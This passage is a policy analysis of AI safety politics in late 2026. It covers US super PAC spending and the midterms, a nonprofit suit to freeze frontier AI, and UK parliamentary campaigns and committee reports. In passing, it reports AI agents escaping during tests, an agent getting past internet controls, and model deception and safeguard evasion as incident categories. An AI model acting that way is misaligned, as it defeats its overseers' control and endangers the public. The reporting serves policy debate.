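The network may have cared more about frightening other legislators than about this seat. That influence is hard to observe because its effect would be bills that nobody writes. There are some signs that it failed. Four California legislators were drafting tough frontier bills by December, and Leading the Future lost some of its own support because of the attack. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he regretted donating. But a state legislator with no wealthy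 allies could still be discouraged by seeing a candidate lose despite $15 million of help.

### Were the midterms a mandate?

Democrats won both chambers, and many of their candidates had criticised AI companies. Newton (2026) argues in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Democrats now have a mandate to rein in frontier developers. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Representative Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor" of a larger political earthquake over AI.

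Tomorrow Together's six wins are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because the group chose its races and this was by some measures the Democrats' best election since Watergate. If each race had been an independent coin toss, the chance of winning all six would have been about 1.6% (0.5⁶). But if the national swing gave each of its candidates a 90% chance, they would all have won about 53% of the time without any help from the group, and more often if the results were correlated, as they tend to be in a wave election.

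Win rates can also support the opposite conclusion. Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but few people would take this to mean that voters wanted lighter regulation. Much of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats. It spent heavily in only one competitive race, in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

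A better test is to compare candidates of the same party. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. If regulation had decided these races, Republicans backed by safety groups should have done noticeably better than those backed by the industry. The tally is too small to rule out some effect, but party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI.

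In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they may have chosen candidates for other reasons. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cites a different poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include people worried only about a data centre being built nearby. Hiscott and Hendrycks consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the results, even though their organisation would benefit from a mandate.

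Local votes on data centres were much more one-sided. According to Stan, voters restricted the facilities in 40 of 41 ballot measures. However, Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Cato is sceptical of most AI regulation, but both facts limit what the count shows about the country as a whole.

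A person can vote against a data centre because of electricity prices, noise or land use and have no view on whether a model might escape its developer's control. A local ban also does not require anyone to test a model, and the developer can build elsewhere. But some voters may have used these measures as their only chance to vote on AI, and the restrictions could slow frontier development if enough places adopt them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

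Hashim concludes that the election made strong federal legislation much more likely, even though it was not "the AI election". That is reasonable, because politicians can act on a mandate even if voters did not mean to give them one. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. The Democratic win probably helped Representative Trahan to drop preemption, but AI super PACs deserve little credit for that win, which much larger forces produced.

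### What the money bought

The clearest effect of the safety groups' spending may be on who sits in Congress. Public First's ten winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both did this work before the group backed them, so the money did not change their views, but it may have helped put them in Congress. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who is drafting the SAFE AI Act, but she too had already worked on AI legislation, introducing a bill on AI and nuclear risks.

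Leading the Future struggled to win the loyalty of the candidates it supported. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who received $200,000 in support, co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The network could still benefit from its allies in Congress, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election, noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few Republican senators could therefore help Leading the Future more than many House winners. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. AI investors copied Fairshake's method because the law followed the spending, though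 that does not prove the spending caused the law.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Of the four, the Alliance for Secure AI is closest to the safety organisations discussed so far. Public Citizen is a consumer group, Heat Initiative works on children's online safety, and Irreplaceable Education Fund campaigns to hold technology companies accountable. Safety groups and consumer groups often want different rules, so their agreement on a freeze is unusual.

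The suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, the law covers much more than competition between companies. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws. The complaint lists five practices that it calls unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

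- recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in general
- releasing models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with a community's health, safety or property. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a 25% chance AI's future goes "really, really badly".

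The nonprofits ask for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, which is difficult when a new model is better at programming but worse at medicine. The orders would not bind other developers.

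#### Standing

Before a court considers any of this, the plaintiffs must show standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, so a fear of future catastrophe is not enough.

The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. This argument has a real chance of succeeding, because the California Supreme Court held in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The companies can reply that some of these groups exist to study and campaign about AI, so spending on that work is no loss. AI is only part of Heat Initiative's work, so it might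 have an easier answer to that than the Alliance for Secure AI.

#### Causation and the court's role

The plaintiffs also have to connect each company's conduct to harm. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, is evidence about OpenAI's conduct but provides little evidence about Meta's. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that the harm was not foreseeable.

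A freeze on future models is harder to justify than an order about past attacks, because nobody can show what a model will do before it exists. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of systems bypassing safety controls credible but considers the existential claims speculative. The plaintiffs' best answer is that if a court waits for proof of a catastrophe, it will be too late to prevent it.

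California judges can also decline to issue an order that would draw them into complex economic policy. The companies will probably point out that the state legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about this kind of case in September, two months before the non-profits filed theirs.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or formal reply from any defendant by 13 November, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December. Even a suit that fails to win a freeze could help safety groups if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents.

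### Suits by states and subscribers

State attorneys general have an easier route, because consumer protection laws generally let them sue without having lost money themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to users. They also want the court to bar self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

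After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had got past its internet controls on 20 September. That incident is a more direct explanation than the motion, though Florida could present the pause as a result of its filing.

Other plaintiffs oppose a slowdown. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming they had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the case rests largely on rival executives' public support for Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. A freeze imposed by a judge would not depend on an agreement between the companies, but if they settled the non-profits'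 suit by jointly promising to slow down, the subscribers could argue that the settlement was another illegal deal.

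## What has engagement changed in the United Kingdom?

Since 2024, British safety organisations have mostly tried to make the government keep a promise to write a frontier AI law. Their American counterparts already have such laws to defend in California, New York and Illinois. By early December 2026, more than a hundred British politicians had backed one group's call for binding rules, two parliamentary committees had called for an AI bill, and the prime minister had made AI safety the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. But ministers had not committed to a bill, and no developer had a legal duty specific to frontier AI.

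### Who decides

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI, and AISI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both departments and attends cabinet, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* A group that wants a frontier AI law therefore has to persuade the Cabinet Office and probably the business department, whose officials might have to prepare the bill.

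On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Cabinet committees meet in private to settle policy that affects several departments, so outside groups will depend on ministers and officials to put their case. The governing Labour Party has a large majority in the House of Commons, so ministers' support usually decides whether a bill passes.

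Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in their fields. For example, the medicines regulator can deal with a diagnostic tool that misses tumours, and the data protection regulator can deal with a company that misuses personal records. None of them is responsible for checking whether a new general-purpose model could escape its developer's control.

AISI does study that question, but it has no statutory powers. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October that AISI could not block the release of a model it considered dangerous. He added that AISI does not certify models. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, confirmed that the whole regime is voluntary for now.

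The US government gives CAISI about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's annual budget is therefore about $80 million, or £60 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised it another £120 million in October, but doesn't give the period this covers. If spread over four years, the money would increase AISI's annual budget by about half. AISI could then test more models, but companies could still refuse to provide them.

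### How outsiders reach them

The most open route is through select committees, groups of MPs or peers who examine government policy and can call witnesses. Anyone can usually send them written evidence. Ministers normally reply to a committee's report within two months, but they do not have to accept its recommendations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety in October. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it will issue separate calls for evidence on particular questions. This suits small groups, which can answer the one question they know about.

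An organisation can also ask an MP to propose an amendment to a government bill. Any MP can table one, but the Speaker selects which amendments the whole House debates, and the government's majority usually decides the vote. A backbencher can propose a complete law through a private member's bill. Twenty MPs win priority for debating time in a ballot each session, and most other private members' bills run out of time unless the government helps them.

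Peers can ask for short debates, which end without a vote. On 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes used one to argue for AI legislation and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of the government's approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A minister then had to reply. Such debates are an easy way for a research institute to get its findings onto the parliamentary record, but they give it only access to lawmakers and do not by themselves change policy.

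A government consultation would let every group comment on a frontier AI bill before ministers introduced it. The government had not published a consultation by September 2025, so groups could not comment this way for at least the first 14 months after the election.

Private briefings are the hardest route to measure. Ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but backbench MPs do not have to. In an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good as effectively as possible, lgonza and a co-author examined ministers' records from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with AI companies and their supporters, including 314 at DSIT. Industry outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 in DSIT's AI meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with DSIT, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

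Ministers also meet companies about investment, jobs and public contracts, so the gap in meetings about safety rules may be smaller than the overall gap. But a group that rarely meets ministers has to rely on others to raise its concerns. Companies can have even closer access to Parliament. For example, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, Lord Booth-Smith, is a member of the House of Lords.

### The bill that never came

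Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, and again at London Tech Week in June 2025. By September 2025 it had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

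The planned bill was narrow. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a critic quoted the government as saying the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The critic expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. So even if ministers had kept their promise, rights groups might have gained little from the bill, while safety groups would have got something close to what they wanted.

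Ministers later talked more about growth than about the bill. Replying to a December 2025 debate on AI safety, Narayan began by talking about investment and new AI growth zones (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In October 2026, the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act.

Ministers may have delayed because they feared discouraging investment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it had also taken important steps on national security. Britain may also not have wanted to upset Washington. AISI gets early access to American models because the companies agree to it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said this was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States", according to Nation.Cymru's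 *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

The American explanation fits Burnham's decision in September 2026 not to sign a Finland-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed it. Jones thought Britain could have signed and then offered to broker an agreement with the United States, so close relations with Washington may not have required the government to stay out.

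Changes of minister probably made the delay worse. Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, and ten months later the government abolished her department. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called this "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. But turnover cannot explain the delay in the first year, when Kyle was in post throughout. He had warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, so he does not seem to have delayed the bill out of disregard for the risk.

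### The case for existing regulators

The government's preference for existing regulators has a reasonable basis. The harm an AI system can do often depends on its use. The same model might summarise a lease for one customer and suggest a drug dose for another, and the medicines regulator knows far more about the second use than a new AI regulator would. Leaving these decisions with existing bodies also spares companies from answering to two regulators about one product. Rob Sherman of Meta similarly told MPs in October that Britain already had sector regulators to build on.

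Voluntary testing has also had some success. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Making testing a legal duty could lead some companies to share only what the law required.

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan told the human rights committee that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that politicians too often saw innovation and safety as a trade-off. His argument supports safeguards in general but leaves open whether they should be voluntary.

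The case for relying on existing regulators is weakest for frontier models. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before there was any product for a sector regulator to examine. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's conclusion that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block one that is unacceptably risky. The fear that a law would drive away cooperative companies is also less convincing now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told MPs that some rules should be binding.

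### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI has run the best-documented British campaign for such rules. About three of its staff contacted parliamentarians they did not know, offered to brief them on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and asked them to sign a statement. The Forum analysis, which mainly evaluates this campaign, dates the first approaches to December 2024. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

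ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, including at least one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterwards. This suggests that the briefings persuaded people, although those who accepted an invitation were probably more open to the message than those who ignored it.

The statement asks for less than ControlAI itself wants. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes three points:

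- Nobel laureates, scientists and AI chief executives have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

A politician can therefore sign because she wants Labour to keep a manifesto promise. The statement does not mention ControlAI's aim of prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. The 125 signatories support regulation but may not agree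 on what it should contain.

#### Was it unusually fast?

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts its speed at or near the top. The table below includes the three campaigns most similar to ControlAI's effort to win individual endorsements at Westminster. Each monthly average is the campaign's number of supporters divided by its length in months.

| Campaign | Supporters | Length | Average per month |
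| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, for AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI's average looks less impressive if only MPs are counted. It had recruited about 46, or 2.9 a month, while the People's Pledge had recruited 7.3 a month. MPs matter most for a new law because the Commons can usually override the Lords, and members of the devolved legislatures do not vote on bills at Westminster. According to the evaluation, ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords combined, so the calculation seems to include supporters from the devolved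 legislatures but not the other members of those legislatures. The 93 supporters at Westminster would be about 6.6% of that total.

The evaluators can fairly reply that ControlAI had a harder task than the People's Pledge or Friends of the Earth. The People's Pledge had a wealthy backer, experienced political organisers and a cause that 61% of the public already supported. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, and its supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI started without contacts and asked politicians to endorse an unfamiliar claim about extinction.

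Still, ControlAI had some advantages that the comparison gives little weight. City AM reports a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people wanted an AI regulator and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems. AI also became more prominent during the campaign, especially after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Some politicians might have backed regulation without a briefing, but the evaluation cannot show how many because it has no comparison group of similar politicians whom ControlAI did not contact.

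It also omits other AI organisations. A think tank with a few trusted contacts in the Cabinet Office might affect policy more than a campaign with a hundred signatures, or much less. The evaluators call ControlAI highly cost-effective and recommend more funding for it, but they compare recruitment and staffing, and they accept that it is not yet known whether the support will lead to legislation. They disclose a conflict of interest: both belong to Torchbearer Community, some of whose founders work for ControlAI, and ControlAI could comment on their draft.

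The Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, is a more demanding comparison. The government included a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it two years later. ControlAI's campaign reached 18 months in mid-2026 without a bill. The Big Ask had far more staff and about 200,000 letter-writers, but it shows that a campaign can get a government to propose a new kind of law within 18 months.

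#### The draft bill and the "kill switch"

ControlAI hired parliamentary lawyers to help write a complete bill, which it presented to Downing Street. In June 2026 it was still asking MPs to introduce the bill. The actor Stephen Fry had endorsed introducing it as a private member's bill. No MP appears to have done so by early December, even though dozens had signed the statement. One reason may be that an MP without a high place in the ballot would get little or no time to debate it.

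An amendment got further. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled a new clause to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, drafted with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have worked as follows:

1. A minister decides that an "AI security or operational emergency" exists. This requires a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life.
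2. The minister can order a data centre or an AI system to shut down.
3. The minister also has to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

The power could stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre, but would be much less effective against one running in Texas.

The evaluators call the tabling of the amendment the first time Parliament had "considered" powers of this kind, though they also write that the House had not yet considered the amendment. The government carried the bill over to the session that began in May. When an MP asked that month whether ministers would change the bill in response to AI risks, the government replied that it would keep the rules on data centres under review. Parliament does not appear to have voted on the amendment by early December.

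In October ministers said they would explore strengthening the same bill against AI systems that evade human control. This is ControlAI's best evidence of uptake. The claim of influence passes Collier's hoop test, because the amendment came seven months earlier and concerned the same bill. But OpenAI's agents had escaped in the meantime, and the October announcement included no shutdown power and no reference to superintelligence. The incidents explain ministers' new interest better than the amendment does, though ministers may have learned from the amendment that they could use this bill.

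### Two committees, two kinds of AI bill

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. Four of its 12 members, including Sobel, are on ControlAI's list of supporters. Yet the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee started its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

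It called for an AI bill, a ban on some uses of AI, and an independent regulator that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions. One of its main complaints was that large developers can pass legal liability to their customers, who often know less about the system and have less money. Under its plan, companies throughout the supply chain would have to look for and prevent human rights risks. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations.

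The business committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Only one of its 11 members, Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list, but its recommendations came much closer to what safety groups want than the human rights committee's did. Signatures were therefore a poor guide to a committee's recommendations. Its remit, its witnesses and when it took evidence seem to have mattered more. The human rights committee took most of its evidence before the summer's escapes, while the business committee held its main hearing after them.

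*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks:

- No definition of unacceptable harm
- No legal right for the government to examine models
- No independent verification of safety claims
- Too few controls on training, testing and internal use
- No required safety evidence before release
- No mandatory incident reporting
- No power to halt a model
- Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
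- Inadequate rules on liability and redress
- Too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL's summary, a new regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or testing, block a release, or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

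A good reason to keep the regulator separate from AISI is that companies might share less with AISI's researchers if AISI could also stop their products. But a separate regulator would need its own experts or have to depend on AISI's, and AISI already competes with AI companies for staff.

British powers would also have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Britain could keep a model off its own market, depriving the company of British customers, but could not easily pause a training run in California. The powers over training would matter most for Google DeepMind, because it is based in London. They would be of little use against an open-weight model once people around the world had downloaded copies.

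### Where the recommendations came from

The hearing on 13 October supplied much of the evidence. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers as the first witnesses: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, who had both worked at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, and Aengus Lynch. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and then government officials. No one from ControlAI gave evidence that day, though Adler had appeared on its podcast.

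#### The power to halt a model

The strongest evidence for this recommendation came from the government. De Zoete said that AISI could not block a dangerous release, and Little confirmed that no other part of the regime could either. Five weeks later, the report's summary likewise stated that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation.

The former company researchers contributed more to the argument that the gap was urgent. *Guardrails for growth* states that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks, and a footnote cites the answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 as support. These answers appear to have come from the first panel, because the question numbers are low.

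People who now work on AI safety therefore probably contributed to the committee's reasoning, but no public document shows where the committee got the idea of a power to halt models. ControlAI's amendment had proposed such a power in March, and in August the EU's AI Office had gained the power to withdraw a model.

#### Mandatory incident reporting

The committee was considering this recommendation three weeks before it heard the witnesses, so the idea cannot have come from the hearing. On 22 September it published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which listed possible questions for the hearing, including whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of deception by models, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs of failing human control.

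The hearing made the recommendation easier to defend. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that some rules should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic went further and said voluntary commitments were not enough. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter would not endorse a binding legal framework and said his company's priority was standards.

The summer's incidents probably put incident reporting on the agenda, since the September list describes much the same behaviour. A safety organisation may also have briefed the committee beforehand without this appearing in the published record. Byrne said later that he had meant the hearing to show that MPs could not trust voluntary self-regulation, so it is weak evidence that any witness changed his mind.

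The committee's recommendation on whistleblower protection is more closely linked to what the witnesses said. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from reporting concerns, and the committee recommended protected channels for doing so.

### What ministers have done

Ministers acted before either committee could force a decision. On 12 October, the day before the hearing, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced mostly exploratory work on AI incidents, cyber defence and verifying companies' claims. In the Budget later that month, the government funded AISI's expansion and a £100 million biosecurity laboratory.

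The table compares the business committee's main requests with what ministers had announced by early December.

| Request | Government's position | Does it bind developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models before release | More money for AISI's voluntary testing | No |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Support for the verification industry, with details to follow | No |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Considering how companies could report them | Not yet |
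| Power to halt training or release | No such power announced | No |
| An AI Safety and Security Bill | A promise to "legislate wherever necessary" | No |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only current government measure that would create new legal duties, and Parliament had not passed it by early December. It would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI agent attacked a water company, the company would have to report it, but the bill as the government describes it would not require the agent's developer to do so. Ministers could change that, and their October announcement about near misses suggests they have considered it.

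Narayan's words leave the government free to decide that no AI bill is necessary. Officials have been more direct in private, telling companies that Britain expects full visibility of new models and threatening to legislate if necessary, according to Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Such a threat can produce cooperation without a law if companies believe it. They have some reason to doubt it, because the government has gone more than two years without introducing the bill it promised.

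#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main proposal is international. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November, a date given by IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It would rest on four "guardrails":

- People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
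- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three resemble what safety groups and the business committee had asked for, but none is binding. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but they can decline. Even if the G20 agrees on the compact, its members may treat it as a political commitment that they need not turn into law.

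The United States is the largest obstacle, since President Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI. Modest principles that Washington could accept would add little to what American companies already promise. Burnham also said that waiting for the 2027 summit before responding would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

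The business committee had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. So far, the government has made more specific plans for the G20 than for a British law.

#### Why Burnham changed his mind

When Burnham took office, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He has admitted that others had to persuade him to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. By the end of November he was warning MPs of a "tipping point".

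Commentators credit two events in late November: a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and a letter from AISI about the risk that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read parts of the letter to MPs. These events explain his urgency that week, but he had already made frontier AI a main theme of his UN speech in September, when he also promised to use the G20 presidency to seek common standards. The summer's escapes and warnings from industry insiders are more likely reasons for that speech.

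ControlAI's briefing of the prime minister's office does not explain it well, because the briefing took place by May 2026, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. Some officials may have stayed on and passed the information to Burnham's team, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The business committee is somewhat more likely to have influenced the November announcement. In a report published 12 days earlier, it asked ministers to set objectives for the G20 presidency within three months. Burnham then announced four principles to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He had promised a G20 plan in September, before the business committee opened its AI safety inquiry, but the business committee may still have affected the plan's contents or timing. Its call for a domestic bill will be a better test of its influence, because ministers have not yet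 agreed to one.

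## What does technical work for regulators achieve?

AISI's letter to Burnham contained a judgement about frontier models from people who test them, which campaign groups can rarely offer. A few safety organisations do similar work outside government. They supply officials with tests, methods and trained staff, and some of them use tools that governments built.

Some specialists work both for government and for AI organisations. Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). His main job is now leading the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. An official with that background can question a company's test results in detail, but critics can fairly ask how he would treat a former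 employer.

At least one person seems to have lost a job over such ties. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was CAISI's director for four days in 2026 before officials pushed him out. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a report that the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

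Government institutes and outside organisations share methods with each other. AISI wrote Inspect, a free program for running tests on models, which several national institutes and independent evaluators now use, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In the United States, CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods could make developers more willing to let outsiders evaluate their systems.

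### Three arrangements

| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The British government funds AISI's tests and most of its grants | The US government funds CAISI's tests | The Commission funds research contracts |
| Who can test models | AISI, if the developer agrees | Officials from several agencies, if the developer agrees | The Office, or experts it appoints, by legal demand |
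| What outsiders see | Research, software and reports on trends | No new research, as of November 2026 | Some studies |
| Must anyone act on the result? | No | No | No, but the Office can order a developer to reduce risks |

AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had 11 partner organisations by the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, including specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The grants do not entitle recipients to test unreleased models.

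AISI also publishes more than CAISI. Its first report on AI trends, in December 2025, found that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The report was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Leaving them out probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also leaves ministers and outside groups to decide what the findings mean for the law.

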